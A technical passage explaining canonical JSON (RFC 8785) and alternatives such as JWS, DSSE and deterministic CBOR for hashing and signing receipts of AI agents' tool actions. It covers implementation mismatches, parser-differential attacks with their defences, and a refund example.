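| `44b52d02c7e14af6` | `1e+23` | fewest digits |
| `43143ff3c1cb0959` | `1424953923781206.2` | a tie |

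The number in the last row is exactly 1424953923781206.25. Endings of .2 and .3 are equally close and both lead back to it, so the tie is resolved by using the even digit, which gives .2. Rundgren and colleagues left out the full algorithm because it is complicated, and referred implementers to existing code, including Google's JavaScript engine V8. "Not a number" and infinity, which double precision can store but JSON can't express, must cause an error.

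The 2024 erratum covers negative zero. Double precision stores 0 and -0 as different values, but JavaScript writes both as `0`. Someone could therefore change a 0 in a stored record to -0 without changing the digest, and a program that used the record before canonicalising it might behave differently. Under the erratum, a parser should report an error when it reads -0, but a program written from the original RFC alone would accept it. A package for the Elixir programming language, published on Hex, follows the erratum and rejects -0.

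### The order of names

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the current JSON standard, defines an object as an unordered collection and an array as an ordered sequence. A canonicaliser can therefore sort the names in an object without changing the data, but it must keep array elements in their original order. It also sorts the names in objects nested inside other objects or arrays. In the refund, it sorts the six outer names and then the three names inside `args`.

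The sort compares character codes and ignores language settings. Otherwise a Swedish server, where ö comes after z, might produce different bytes from a German one, where ö is usually sorted with o. The sort compares names from left to right, so "agent" precedes "args" because g has a lower code than r. If one name is the beginning of another, the shorter comes first.

The codes are *UTF-16 code units*, the 16-bit numbers that JavaScript, Java and Microsoft's .NET use for text. A character needs either one of these or a surrogate pair. Rundgren and colleagues provide seven names for testing the sort, here in the correct order:

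| Name | UTF-16 code units, in hexadecimal |
|---|---|
| Carriage return | `000d` |
| The digit 1 | `0031` |
| A control character | `0080` |
| ö | `00f6` |
| € | `20ac` |
| Grinning-face emoji | `d83d de00` |
| Hebrew letter dalet with dagesh | `fb33` |

Unicode also gives each character a single number, its *code point*. The emoji's code point is 1F600, higher than the Hebrew letter's FB33, so sorting by code point would swap the last two names. Hopley mistakenly says that JCS sorts by code point. The mistake doesn't affect the refund, whose names use only unaccented English letters and an underscore.

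### The serialiser in a few lines

The last step is to encode the text as UTF-8, because the same character can have different bytes in different encodings. The euro sign, for example, is the three bytes `e2 82 ac` in UTF-8 but two bytes in UTF-16. Every character in the refund record takes one byte in UTF-8, so its 139 characters become 139 bytes. The first eight are `7b 22 61 67 65 6e 74 22`, which encode `{"agent"`.

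The whole procedure fits into a short function that calls itself for each nested value:

```
canonical_bytes(value):
    return encode_utf8(write(value))

write(value):
    if value is null, true or false:
        return "null", "true" or "false"
    if value is a number:
        stop if it is NaN or infinite
        return the number in JavaScript's format
    if value is a string:
        stop if it contains half a surrogate pair
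        return the string in quotes, with the required escapes
    if value is an array:
        parts = write(element) for each element, in the given order
        return "[" + parts joined by "," + "]"
    if value is an object:
        names = the object's names, sorted by UTF-16 code units
        parts = write(name) + ":" + write(value[name]) for each name
        return "{" + parts joined by "," + "}"
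```

When the function reaches `args`, it calls itself on the inner object and inserts the 55-character result into the outer text. Running the procedure on its own output gives the same 139 bytes, so a verifier doesn't need to know whether a received record was already canonical.

The canonicalization function can't detect duplicate names because most parsers discard one of the two values before it runs, so the check has to happen during parsing. Negative zero also has to be caught during parsing if the parser turns it into an ordinary 0.

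### One changed character

Suppose someone at the shop changes the amount in the untidy record from `4.99e3` to `4991`, one cent more. The canonical text is still 139 bytes long, and only the 48th byte changes, from `30` to `31`, a difference of one bit in 1,112. The digest changes from H10 to H11, probably in about half of its 256 bits.

Changing `4.99e3` to `4990.0` would leave the digest at H10, but putting the amount in quotation marks would change the digest, because `"4990"` is a string and `4990` is a number. Adding a space after "refund" inside the quotation marks would also change the digest, even if the refund tool ignored the space.

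### What canonical JSON leaves alone

JCS does not check whether a record makes sense. It accepts an amount of "banana" or a decision of "alow" because both are valid JSON strings. It also doesn't enforce that `reason` is a required field, or treat a missing reason and a reason of `null` as the same when they should be.

The record format therefore needs a *schema*, which defines the fields a record must have and what each may contain, and the software must check each record against it before hashing. Hopley requires verifiers to reject a record with a wrong type instead of quietly repairing it. If one verifier turned `"4990"` into `4990` and another hashed the record as received, they would get different digests. If a system accepts two names for one field, such as `tx_id` and `transaction_id`, it must replace the alternative name with the standard one before canonicalisation.

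Text that looks identical can also have different bytes. Unicode can represent é as one character, `c3 a9` in UTF-8, or as an e followed by a combining accent, `65 cc 81`. *Unicode normalisation* would convert one form into the other, but JCS requires every component to pass text on unchanged. If customers' names or messages go into the record, the shop can require one form in its schema and reject the other.

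The scheme also ignores meaning. These two requests might ask for the same refund:

```
{"tool":"refund","order":"A-1017","amount":"49.90","currency":"EUR"}
{"action":"reimburse","order_id":"a-1017","cents":4990}
```

A program needs to be told that "reimburse" means "refund" in this shop, that order numbers ignore capitals, that 4990 cents is 49.90 euros and that the currency is the euro unless otherwise stated before it can treat these requests as equal. The rules of JSON include none of this. *Semantic normalisation* is a separate step, done before canonicalisation, that uses this information to turn requests with the same effect into the same data.

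### Faramesh's canonical action

Faramesh, the checkpoint between agents and their tools, does both. Fatmi defines a *canonical action representation* with seven parts: who is acting, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, how far the effects could reach, and the context. The software extracts these from the agent's request, fills in default values, replaces synonyms with words from a fixed vocabulary, and puts the fields in a fixed order. It then hashes the result, and the policy engine receives only the canonical version of the action.

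Fatmi illustrates this with three requests to deploy a payments service: the English sentence "Deploy the payments service to production.", a JSON object with the tool "deploy" and the environment "prod", and a JSON object with the action "release" and the environment "production". All three become the operation "deploy" on the resource "payments" in the environment "production", so they have the same digest. JCS would give the two objects different bytes and could not match either to the sentence.

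Normalising the words in a request protects the policy as well as the digest. If a rule limits "refund" to 100 euros and the agent asks to "reimburse" 499, a policy engine that compares words may not apply the limit. After normalisation, the request and the rule use the same word.

But a mistake in normalisation can be worse than one in formatting. If the software fails to recognise that two requests are equal, the shop gets two digests for one action and perhaps a false alarm. If it wrongly treats two different requests as equal, they share a digest, and approval for one may cover the other. In one of Fatmi's examples, Faramesh removes a trailing space from an email's text and drops an extra field whose value is `null`. Both changes seem harmless in an email, but a trailing space could matter in a file name or a password.

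Fatmi reports that 10,000 test runs all gave the same digest. That supports the claim that the process is repeatable, but doesn't show that it treats the right requests as equal. The variations in Fatmi's test workloads, such as reordered parameters and "prod" for "production", come from a list written for the purpose, and a real agent may phrase a request in ways that aren't on the list. Fatmi counts the canonicaliser among the components that users have to trust, along with the decision engine and the log.

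The shop can make this trust easier to check by keeping the agent's original request, or a digest of it, next to the normalised action. A reviewer could then reapply the normalisation rules and compare the results. The reviewer would need the same version of the rules, because adding "reimburse" as a synonym for "refund" changes the digests of later requests. Hopley's format identifies the version of its formatting rules in a field called `canon_version`, which is part of the hashed record. Faramesh's synonyms and defaults would need a version number too.

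A verifier would also need to know how Faramesh orders its fields. In the email example, the final text starts with `tool` and ends with `body`, but JCS would put `body` first and `tool` last. A standard JCS library would therefore produce a different digest from the same data.

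## Where two implementations produce different bytes

Faramesh orders its fields differently from JCS, so the mismatch shows up in the first record anyone compares. Most differences between canonicalisers are harder to find because they affect only certain numbers, characters or missing fields. The shop's software and an auditor's may compute the same digests for ten thousand refunds and then different digests for the next one, which looks exactly like tampering to the auditor.

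### Numbers that change on the way

Python, a programming language in which many agents run, has a built-in module called `json`. It follows its own rules for writing numbers:

| Number in the record | JCS | Python's `json` |
|---|---|---|
| `9007199254740993` | `9007199254740992` | `9007199254740993` |
| `1.0` | `1` | `1.0` |
| `-0.0` | `0`, or an error under the 2024 erratum | `-0.0` |
| `0.00001` | `0.00001` | `1e-05` |
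| `1e20` | `100000000000000000000` | `1e+20` |
| `49.90` | `49.9` | `49.9` |

The number in the first row is 2^53 + 1, the first whole number that double precision can't store exactly. JavaScript rounds it, but Python keeps whole numbers exact at any size, so programs in the two languages compute different digests for the same transaction number.

The second row causes trouble more often. JavaScript doesn't distinguish 1.0 from 1, while Python does, so a quantity of `1.0` becomes `1` when the record passes through a JavaScript service. If the shop hashes the record in Python before and after that, the two digests differ.

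Even people who write about exponent formatting can get it wrong. Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)*, a textbook chapter about these faults, tells readers to write exponents without a plus sign. The test values published by Rundgren and colleagues include `1e+21`, so a program that followed the chapter would fail on that number.

Both columns agree on 49.90, but a decimal fraction is still a poor way to record money. If two components add fees of 0.10 and 0.20 euros, the one using double precision gets 0.30000000000000004 and the one using decimal arithmetic gets 0.3. Rundgren and colleagues expect applications to avoid floating-point numbers for money because of such rounding. In Acta's example of a spending receipt, Farley nevertheless writes the amount as the number `99.50`, which JCS turns into `99.5`.

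Storing money as whole cents, and any number that might exceed 2^53 as a string, avoids these problems, but only if the software leaves the strings unchanged. Some parsers immediately convert strings that they recognise as dates or large numbers. Rundgren and colleagues show such a parser turning the string `"2019-01-28T07:45:10Z"` into `"2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z"` and `"055"` into `"55"`, which changes the canonical bytes. The program should therefore hash the original string and convert a separate copy for its calculations.

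### Accents, half an emoji and optional escapes

The customer name Zoé may be stored with one form of é in the order system and the other in the support system, which gives the two systems different digests. If a database silently converts one form to the other, a receipt that nobody edited will no longer match its digest. The shop should therefore convert text to one form when it arrives, before hashing it.

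Half a surrogate pair usually comes from careless cutting. JavaScript counts most emoji as two units, so a program that shortens a complaint to 256 units may cut an emoji in half. Three programs could then do three different things with the remaining half, `\ud83d`:

- A JCS program stops with an error.
- Python accepts it and writes it out again, according to Python's *json*, the module's official documentation.
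- A more forgiving program replaces it with �, the character U+FFFD.

Replacement is the most dangerous of these because every half of a split character becomes the same replacement character, so different messages can have the same digest. Nora Foundation describes how the signature can then be valid even though the verifier sees different text from what the signer received. An implementation can prevent this by rejecting the text or by cutting it only between whole characters.

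Implementations can also escape characters differently. By default, Python writes the euro sign as `"\u20ac"`, which is eight bytes including the quotation marks, while JCS writes `"€"`, which is five. Any JSON parser reads both as the same text, so the difference shows up only in the digest. The fault stays hidden as long as records contain only ASCII letters, digits and punctuation.

### Sorted JSON is not JCS

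Many programmers' first attempt at canonical JSON in Python is `json.dumps(record, sort_keys=True)`, which sorts the names in an object. For a record with a city and a fee, it gives the first of these lines, while JCS gives the second:

```
{"city": "K\u00f6ln", "fee": 1.0}
{"city":"Köln","fee":1}
```

The first line is 33 bytes long and the second 24. Python's documented options can remove the extra spaces and the escape, but the fee remains `1.0`. The module also writes NaN and infinity by default, although neither is valid JSON.

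Nora Foundation points out that Python also sorts keys differently from JCS, because it compares strings by code point. Suppose an agent posts a table of reactions whose keys include the grinning-face emoji, U+1F600, and the Hebrew letter U+FB33. JCS compares UTF-16 code units, so it puts the emoji first, while Python puts the Hebrew letter first, and the digests differ.

AegisAgent (2026), a project that checks and records agents' actions, has the same incompatibility. Its scheme, aegis-jcs-1, requires sorting by Unicode code point, despite its name. An auditor with a standard JCS library would get matching digests for most AegisAgent receipts because the format's own field names are all ASCII. But the format allows additional fields, and an emoji in one of their names could make a genuine receipt fail verification.

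AegisAgent's design record, *aegis-jcs-1 canonicalization scheme for action_hash* (2026), explains why the project created a separate scheme. The project needed identical hashes from software in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust, and didn't trust four JCS libraries to agree on details such as number formatting. JCS does specify the format of every number, though libraries get it wrong. The published rules of aegis-jcs-1 only reject NaN and infinity. Under those rules, the project's Python code could write `1.0` and its TypeScript code `1`, and both would comply, so only the project's tests could rule out the mismatch.

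Limiting names to ASCII avoids the sorting problem, because sorting by code points, UTF-16 code units or UTF-8 bytes then gives the same order. The Elixir package MPP supports only ASCII names. The shop can limit its own field names to ASCII, but it can't control the names inside a tool's arguments. It could store those arguments as a list of name and value pairs, or hash their original bytes separately.

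### Missing fields and unordered lists

The first receipt in a chain has no predecessor. A program could express this in three ways:

```
{"decision":"allow","previous":null}
{"decision":"allow","previous":""}
{"decision":"allow"}
```

Setting a field to `null`, setting it to an empty string and omitting it produce three different digests, and JCS doesn't specify which to use. Farley requires omitting the field. AegisAgent uses an empty string for the first receipt's predecessor but `null` for other absent values. Either convention works as long as everyone follows it. Mismatches usually occur because a library drops empty fields when it saves a record, or fills in `null` for every defined field that has no value. A schema should therefore specify, for each optional field, whether to omit the field or write `null` when the value is absent, and reject the alternative.

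This choice also affects later versions of a format. Sirkkavaara omits optional blocks that don't apply, so a record without them has the same bytes as one from software that doesn't support them. If new software wrote `null` instead, loading and saving any old record would change its digest.

Lists that represent sets need a precisely defined sort order. Farley's August draft sorts the names of policy files by code point, while the JCS rules in the same draft sort the names in an object by UTF-16 code unit. A programmer who reuses the JCS sorting function for the files gets the wrong policy digest if two file names contain certain pairs of unusual characters. The draft also requires "lexicographic" sorting for the permissions in `action_ref` without specifying which kind.

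### One signature, two readings

The failures so far mostly produce false alarms. Duplicate names can do the opposite and make a forged record pass.

Suppose the shop signs an approval for 4990 cents, and someone who can edit the stored text adds a second amount:

```
{"amount_minor":4990,"amount_minor":499000,"decision":"allow","order":"A-1017"}
```

The attacker doesn't have the shop's key, but the verifier's parser keeps the first value when a name is repeated, so it discards the 499000. The verifier canonicalises what is left, gets the bytes that the shop signed, and reports a valid signature. The payment service then reads the same text with Python, which by default keeps the last value, and pays out 4,990 euros. If the verifier kept the last value and the payment service the first, the attacker would only have to swap the two amounts.

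The attack works because the signature covers the canonical bytes, while the next program reads the original text. In Acta, for example, the signer sends the original payload and uses the canonical version only to compute the signature. If two parsers interpret the payload differently, a program can act on data that differs from what the verifier checked.

Large numbers allow the same attack without a duplicate. If the signed record refers to payment 9007199254740992, an attacker can change the last digit to 3. A verifier that uses double precision rounds the new number back to the original and accepts the signature, but a Python program reads the new number exactly and refunds someone else's payment.

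Both attacks fail if the verifier rejects bad input before checking the signature. Rundgren and colleagues require the program to check first that the data is valid I-JSON, then that it follows the conventions of the application, and only then that the signature is correct. If any check fails, it must abort the operation. Python's parser doesn't reject duplicates by itself, but its documentation describes a hook, `object_pairs_hook`, that receives all the pairs in an object:

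```
def no_duplicates(pairs):
    names = [name for name, value in pairs]
    if len(names) != len(set(names)):
        raise ValueError("duplicate name")
    return dict(pairs)

record = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=no_duplicates)
```

As a second precaution, the verifier can pass on the canonical bytes it has just checked instead of the text it received, so the duplicate never reaches the payment service.

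### How the Acta draft contradicted itself

Two correct JCS libraries still produce different bytes if their users give them different objects. This happened with Acta, whose specification described the signing input in two incompatible ways.

An Acta receipt in its usual form has two parts, a `payload` with the decision and a `signature`. In the version of 25 April 2026, Farley first told implementers to canonicalise the payload and sign the resulting bytes. A later section required the signature to cover the SHA-256 digest of the canonical bytes instead. That section also redefined "payload" as the whole receipt without its signature. With most fields left out, the two candidates for canonicalisation were:

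```
{"decision":"allow","tool_name":"refund"}
{"payload":{"decision":"allow","tool_name":"refund"}}
```

The second is 12 bytes longer, and hashing it before signing changes the input again. If one developer had written a signer from the first description and another had written a verifier from the second, both would have followed the draft, but every genuine receipt would have failed verification.

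A reader, Sam Gardner, noticed the extra hash. In the next version, posted on 28 June, Farley removed it and told implementers not to hash the bytes before signing. But Farley left the second definition of "payload" in place, so the draft still described two different objects.

Michael Msebenzi then found the remaining contradiction by building an independent verifier from the June text and comparing its results with published bytes. According to the change log on the IETF's website, checking the software in use showed that both descriptions were accurate, because there were two kinds of receipt. In the newer kind, the signature covers only the payload. The older, flat kind keeps its fields at the top level instead of in a `payload` part, and its signature covers everything except the signature itself. The August version describes both and requires a program to identify the kind of receipt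 before computing anything.

Msebenzi's review found several other problems:

- The draft hadn't specified where in the receipt the previous receipt's digest belongs.
- It fixed the length of a signature at 128 characters while recommending an algorithm with longer signatures, so a strict verifier would have rejected all of them.
- Its 24-hour limit on a receipt's age would have ruled out almost every receipt in an audit.
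- It didn't explain how to tell left from right in the tree of digests that lets an issuer reveal one field at a time. With five fields, the correct proof for the last one contains a single digest, but a program that pads the tree to eight places expects three.

The August version corrects all of these. It also settles how to compute the link between receipts, which existing programs had done differently. Some hashed only the payload, and some encoded the digest as base64url instead of hexadecimal. The new version also removes a field that identified the software that had verified the receipt. Nobody could have produced that field as described, because it was part of the data that the issuer signs before any verifier sees it.

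The eleven implementations listed in the April draft were unlikely to reveal the problem earlier. Eight came from ScopeBlind or its Veritas Acta project, and none of the other three produced receipts. A company's own signer and verifier can agree whatever the specification says, because the same people wrote both. Msebenzi had to work from the text, so the exercise exposed gaps in it.

### Tests that catch the difference

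A *test vector* is a published input together with the exact bytes, digest or error that a correct program must produce. The refund for order A-1017 would be a poor test vector because its text is plain ASCII. If the harness stores the amount and version as whole numbers, Python's sorted JSON without spaces gives the same 139 bytes as JCS. The Python program would pass the test but produce different bytes from JCS once a receipt contained an accented letter.

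Sirkkavaara's test vectors for the Vaara format include a record with é, Ü, ï and the euro sign. A program that sorts its JSON but escapes these characters computes a different identifier and fails the test, which Sirkkavaara calls the easiest way to catch such a program. The vectors come with a checking program that uses a JCS library and a signature library but none of Vaara's own code, so a mistake in Vaara's code can't carry over into the check.

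Farley's minimum set of tests includes a chain of three receipts, an altered proof that must fail and a tree with five fields. It doesn't mention large integers, unusual names or broken surrogates, so anyone implementing Acta also needs tests for JCS itself. Nora Foundation says the existing reference collection has about 286,000 cases. For numbers, Rundgren and colleagues also suggest generating random values and comparing the results with the output of Google's V8.

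Canonicalising a record twice with the same program and comparing the results does not detect differences between implementations. A program that always sorts keys by code point passes this test even if another implementation sorts them differently.

Tests across languages are useful because languages differ in how they serialize JSON. Hopley reports identical bytes from eight JCS implementations in eight languages. AegisAgent tests its implementations in four languages against two shared files of expected results, one for actions and one for chains of receipts, and a mismatch stops the build. In early June 2026, however, its specification still listed the Rust version of the receipt test as awaiting verification. Such tests also cover only the cases in the files, and implementations that agree with each other may all differ from JCS, as AegisAgent's do by design.

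Even when JCS libraries agree, two implementations can produce different bytes if the data differs before it reaches the libraries. Hopley gives timestamps, duplicate names and inconsistent field names as examples. Test vectors for a receipt format should therefore start from the raw input and include records that the software must reject. For the shop, these would include records with a second `amount_minor`, half of an emoji's surrogate pair, a transaction number above the safe integer limit, or a `null` where the schema requires the field to be absent.

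Finally, a verifier has to identify which rules to apply. AegisAgent calls its rules aegis-jcs-1 and will name any changed version aegis-jcs-2, so that old receipts remain verifiable under the old rules. But it stores that name outside the hashed part of the receipt. Someone with access to the log could change the name without changing the digest, and a verifier that relied on it would apply the wrong rules to a genuine receipt. Nora Foundation says its format signs the scheme's name along with the record, but the sample code in the chapter removes the block containing the name before signing.

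A name inside the signed data needs a single spelling. Sirkkavaara requires verifiers to accept "jcs-rfc8785", "JCS" and "jcs-json-v1" as labels for the same algorithm and recommends the first for new receipts. Because the issuer signs the label too, two programs that spell it differently sign different bytes for the same decision.

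## Alternatives to canonical JSON

Most mismatches between implementations occur because the verifier rebuilds the signed bytes from the data, and its software may rebuild them differently. If the signer keeps the exact bytes it signed, the verifier can check the signature against those bytes before parsing them. Differences in spacing, escapes or number formatting then can't make a valid receipt fail verification.

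Canonicalisation can also be a security risk, because a canonicaliser has to parse a record before its signature is verified, so an attacker can feed it any input. Google Summer of Code's *in-toto* recommends that developers avoid canonicalisation for security reasons. It describes a project for in-toto, a framework that produces signed metadata for software supply chains. The project was to replace in-toto's old signature format, which depended on canonicalisation.

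X41's *2023 security audit report* on in-toto warned that programs might interpret the same JSON in different ways, although it found no direct security flaw from this. It recommended replacing JSON with a strictly defined format. That goes further than storing exact bytes, because the stored bytes may still be ambiguous JSON.

Some of the distrust of canonicalisation comes from XML signatures. A contributor to the IETF mailing-list thread *Plain text JSON digital signatures* blamed much of their trouble on confusion about which part of the stored data the signature covered, rather than on canonicalisation. Acta's two definitions of "payload" were a mistake of this kind, and a better canonicaliser wouldn't have prevented it.

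### JSON Web Signature

Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*, define a format on the IETF's standards track that can sign any sequence of bytes. To sign the 52-byte record `{"order":"A-1017","amount":"49.90","currency":"EUR"}`, the shop's software does the following:

1. It writes a header that names the signature algorithm, such as `{"alg":"EdDSA"}`.
2. It converts the header and the record separately to base64url.
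3. It joins the two results with a full stop and signs this text.
4. It adds another full stop and the signature, also in base64url.

The text to sign in step 3 is 91 bytes long:

```
eyJhbGciOiJFZERTQSJ9.eyJvcmRlciI6IkEtMTAxNyIsImFtb3VudCI6IjQ5LjkwIiwiY3VycmVuY3kiOiJFVVIifQ
```

The verifier reads the header, checks the signature over the first two parts exactly as they arrived, and then decodes the record. The JSON therefore doesn't need consistent formatting. The record in Jones and colleagues' worked example contains line breaks, which the encoding preserves like any other bytes.

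The header is JSON, though, and the verifier has to parse it before checking the signature. Jones and colleagues require parsers either to reject duplicate names there or to use the last value. The header can also set the algorithm to "none", which means the record has no signature. A verifier that accepted any algorithm in the header would accept a forged refund, so it needs its own list of permitted algorithms.

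### DSSE and its payload type

The designers of DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) rejected JWS because they thought it had too many insecure features and implementations. DSSE has no signed header. The signer supplies the record's bytes and a *payload type*, a string that identifies both the encoding and the meaning of the record. The software combines them into one sequence of bytes, called the *pre-authentication encoding*, and signs that:

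```
DSSEv1 32 application/vnd.shop.refund+json 52 {"order":"A-1017","amount":"49.90","currency":"EUR"}
```

The numbers are the lengths in bytes of the payload type and the record. Without them, the type `a` with the record `b c` and the type `a b` with the record `c` would both become `a b c`, so a signature for one would also be valid for the other. With the lengths, they become `1 a 3 b c` and `3 a b 1 c`.

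The payload type also prevents one kind of signed message from being mistaken for another. Suppose the shop also signs refund estimates, with the same three fields. Without a type, a customer could present a signed estimate as an approved refund. DSSE's specification therefore recommends a type specific to the application and advises against a general one such as `application/json`.

The software usually puts the result into a JSON envelope, where S1 stands for the signature:

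```
{
  "payload": "eyJvcmRlciI6IkEtMTAxNyIsImFtb3VudCI6IjQ5LjkwIiwiY3VycmVuY3kiOiJFVVIifQ==",
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.shop.refund+json",
  "signatures": [{"sig": "S1"}]
}
```

To verify the refund, a program decodes the payload, rebuilds the pre-authentication encoding and checks the signature. It then checks that it supports the payload type before parsing the record. The envelope may contain a key identifier, but the signature doesn't cover it, so the program may use it only to find a likely key among those it already trusts.

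The program must then pass on the same bytes it checked. If the payment service opened the envelope again with another parser, an attacker could repeat the duplicate-name attack on the envelope by adding a second `payload` for 4,990 euros, which the service might read instead.

A receipt format can use a payload type with canonical JSON. Mindburn's proposed receipt design for AI agents canonicalises the record with JCS and recommends a payload type so that nobody can reuse a signature for another class of statement.

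### What the shop has to keep

With either format, the shop has to keep the record's original bytes and the signature, plus the header for JWS or the payload type for DSSE. If it keeps only the decoded record in a database, the database may later return the same data with different spacing or a different order of names. The amount is still 49.90 euros, but the signature no longer matches and nobody can repair it. The shop can keep a parsed copy for searching alongside the original.

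Base64 offers some protection here because a database that reformats the envelope doesn't change the encoded string inside it. JWS's *detached* mode lacks this protection because the signature is sent separately from the record. ETSI's *Adding JSS signature*, a change request at the European standards body, warns that detached signatures may fail because the recipient has to reproduce the exact payload and JSON allows several ways to write it. The request adds another signature scheme to make verification more reliable.

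The Internet-Draft *JWS/CT* (2022) combines detached JWS with JCS. The record stays readable, which helps with debugging and logs. The verifier must canonicalise it before checking the signature, so this approach still carries the risks of canonicalisation.

### What exact bytes can't do

The bigger loss is that two parties can no longer record the same decision independently and get the same digest. If the payment service keeps its own record of the refund, with the same fields and values but written by different software, an auditor can compare the two records by their JCS digests. Digests of the exact bytes would differ unless the two programs happened to write JSON the same way, so the auditor would need both full records and have to compare them field by field. The companies could agree on one way to write the records, but that would also be a form of canonicalisation.

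Some parts of Acta depend on rebuilding JSON objects from their values. One is the reference that two policy engines can compute separately. Another is evidence from an outside authority, which Farley allows a receipt to include, for example to show that a compliance check succeeded. The authority signs a small object with the type of evidence, its state, a reference and, if there is one, a date. The receipt contains these values but not the object itself, so the verifier rebuilds the object, canonicalises it and checks the authority's signature. If Acta used exact bytes instead of canonical JSON, the receipt would have to include a copy of whatever the authority signed.

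Signing the exact bytes also leaves room for ambiguous records. An attacker without the key can't add a second "amount" field to a signed record, but the shop can sign a record that already has two. The verifier still has to reject duplicate names and check the record against its schema.

### Deterministic CBOR

CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation) stores roughly the same kinds of data as JSON, but in binary form. The IETF's *RFC 8949* (2020) defines it and, unlike JCS, is a full Internet Standard. Section 4.2 contains optional rules for *deterministic* encoding, which aim to give equal data the same bytes. Under these rules, a refund of 4990 cents looks like this:

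| Bytes, in hexadecimal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `a3` | an object with three pairs |
| `65 6f 72 64 65 72` | "order" |
| `66 41 2d 31 30 31 37` | "A-1017" |
| `68 63 75 72 72 65 6e 63 79` | "currency" |
| `63 45 55 52` | "EUR" |
| `6c 61 6d 6f 75 6e 74 5f 6d 69 6e 6f 72` | "amount_minor" |
| `19 13 7e` | 4990 |

The CBOR encoding is 43 bytes, compared with 55 in canonical JSON. Each string starts with a byte that contains its type and length, so CBOR needs no quotation marks or escape codes, and there is no whitespace to remove.

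The deterministic rules remove most of the remaining choices in how to encode data. Numbers and lengths must take their shortest form, so 4990 can't be written as `1a 00 00 13 7e`, which ordinary CBOR allows. Every string, list and object must begin with its length, whereas ordinary CBOR lets a program start writing before it knows the length and mark the end later.

Names follow the order of their encoded bytes. Each encoding starts with the name's length, so "order" comes before "currency" and "amount_minor" comes last, the reverse of the JCS order. The RFC also describes an older order that puts the shortest encoding first. The two orders can differ when an object mixes text and numbers as names, but they agree when all the names in a receipt are text.

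CBOR can store whole numbers up to 2^64 − 1 exactly, so it preserves the transaction number 9007199254740993, but a JavaScript program may round the number when reading it.

### The choices CBOR leaves open

The IETF rules leave several decisions to the application, including whether 1.0 and 1 count as the same number. The draft *dCBOR* (McNally, 2025) converts 1.0 to the whole number 1, encoded as the single byte `01`, while the draft *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* (Bormann, 2025) keeps it as a floating-point number, encoded as `f9 3c 00`. *dCBOR* also converts negative zero to an ordinary 0, while *CDE* preserves it. So "deterministic CBOR" isn't precise enough for a receipt specification if any field can contain a decimal number.

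Text has a similar gap. The RFC allows any valid UTF-8, so the two Unicode forms of é in "Zoé" still give different digests. McNally requires encoders to use one normalised form and decoders to reject the other.

Duplicate names are invalid in CBOR, but a general-purpose decoder does not have to reject them. It may pass all of them on or silently drop some. If an attacker could interfere with the data, the IETF text warns against using decoders that drop entries. McNally requires decoders to reject duplicates.

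These questions are still unsettled. In a mailing-list message, McNally reported that the chairs of the IETF's CBOR working group had parked Bormann's draft because it did not reach rough consensus. The group then started a new document, *CBOR Serialization and Determinism* (Lundblade, 2026), which defines its own deterministic form and was still a draft in its 29 July 2026 version.

Bormann points out that even with a finished standard, the application must not represent the same thing in two ways. Applications that use JCS must also avoid this.

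### Agent Flight Recorder's measurements

Bindschaedler and colleagues chose deterministic CBOR for Agent Flight Recorder because JSON allows ambiguous floating-point numbers, names in any order and different Unicode forms. This is a good argument against ordinary JSON but a weaker one against JCS, which already fixes the number format and the order of names. Neither JCS nor the core CBOR rules fix the Unicode problem.

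They also measured the cost of recording an event, using 10,000 synthetic events in each of 30 runs:

| | Median time per event | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON, no fixed schema | 20.3 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| Agent Flight Recorder's schema in deterministic CBOR | 6.0 microseconds | 476 bytes |

CBOR looks more than three times as fast as JSON and its output 75% larger, but Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that the schema and the encoding changed together, so the figures can't show the effect of either alone. The extra bytes probably come from the schema, which records much more about each event. CBOR was smaller than JSON for the three facts of the refund.

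They attribute the speed to encoding structured fields directly, which avoids Python's slow handling of nested objects in `json.dumps`. The test compared CBOR only with `json.dumps`, without JCS, so it doesn't show whether CBOR is faster than canonical JSON. The difference is about 14 microseconds, which hardly matters for a refund. Adding the hash chain raised the median to 48.2 microseconds.

### Which to use

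| | Canonical JSON (JCS) | Exact signed bytes (JWS, DSSE) | Deterministic CBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone recompute the digest from equal data? | yes | only if both programs write the same bytes | yes, if both make the same choices about numbers and text |
| Can people read it? | yes | after decoding the base64, if the record is text | only with a conversion tool |
| What must software parse before checking the signature? | the whole record, if it rebuilds the bytes | only the JWS header or DSSE envelope | the whole record, if it rebuilds the bytes |
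| Does it fit tools that use JSON? | directly | yes, after unpacking | only after conversion |

CBOR suits small devices, systems that already use it, and records with a lot of binary data. In a company whose tools all use JSON, converting records between the two formats creates a new source of digest mismatches. For example, CBOR can store a SHA-256 digest as 32 raw bytes, but JSON has no type for raw bytes, so under the IETF conversion advice the digest becomes a 43-character string. If another program converts the record back to CBOR without knowing what the string represents, it stores the string as text instead of restoring the 32 bytes, and the record's own digest changes.

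Hashing the exact bytes suits the shop's event record. The record contains a time and a sequence number from the shop's own log, so nobody else needs to produce it independently. The decision body's digest, however, is useful only if a retry, another policy engine or an auditor can compute it independently, which favours JCS.

The shop can combine canonical JSON with DSSE. It canonicalises the decision body once, stores the resulting bytes and puts their digest in an event record that it signs with DSSE. A verifier can then hash the stored decision body and check the signature without a canonicaliser. If the shop's JCS library turns out to have a bug, the old receipts still verify, but an auditor who rebuilds an affected decision body with a correct library will get a different digest.

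## Using the hash as the receipt's name

The shop's two event records for the refund both contain H7, the digest of the decision body, but not the body itself. To find the body again, the shop can store its canonical bytes under H7, using the digest as a file name or database key. This is *content addressing*, and H7 is then the body's *content address*. Any program that fetches the body can check it on arrival:

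```
fetch(name):
    bytes = whatever the store returns for name
    stop if "sha256:" + hex(SHA-256(bytes)) is not name
    return bytes
```

A program that looks up a receipt by an ordinary key such as `refund-4181` has to trust the database to return the right record. If the key is a content address, the program can accept the record from a backup, the customer or a stranger's server, because a changed amount would give a different digest. The store can still lose or withhold the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that, in their flight recorder, a digest on a public blockchain proves that someone committed to a record, but the parties need a separate arrangement to keep the content available.

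A record can't contain its own address, since adding the address would change the bytes. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a design that ties an agent's claims to its evidence, therefore keeps receipts and verification results out of the event list it hashes. The shop also can't correct a record in place, so it has to write a new one, with a new address, and state which record the new one replaces.

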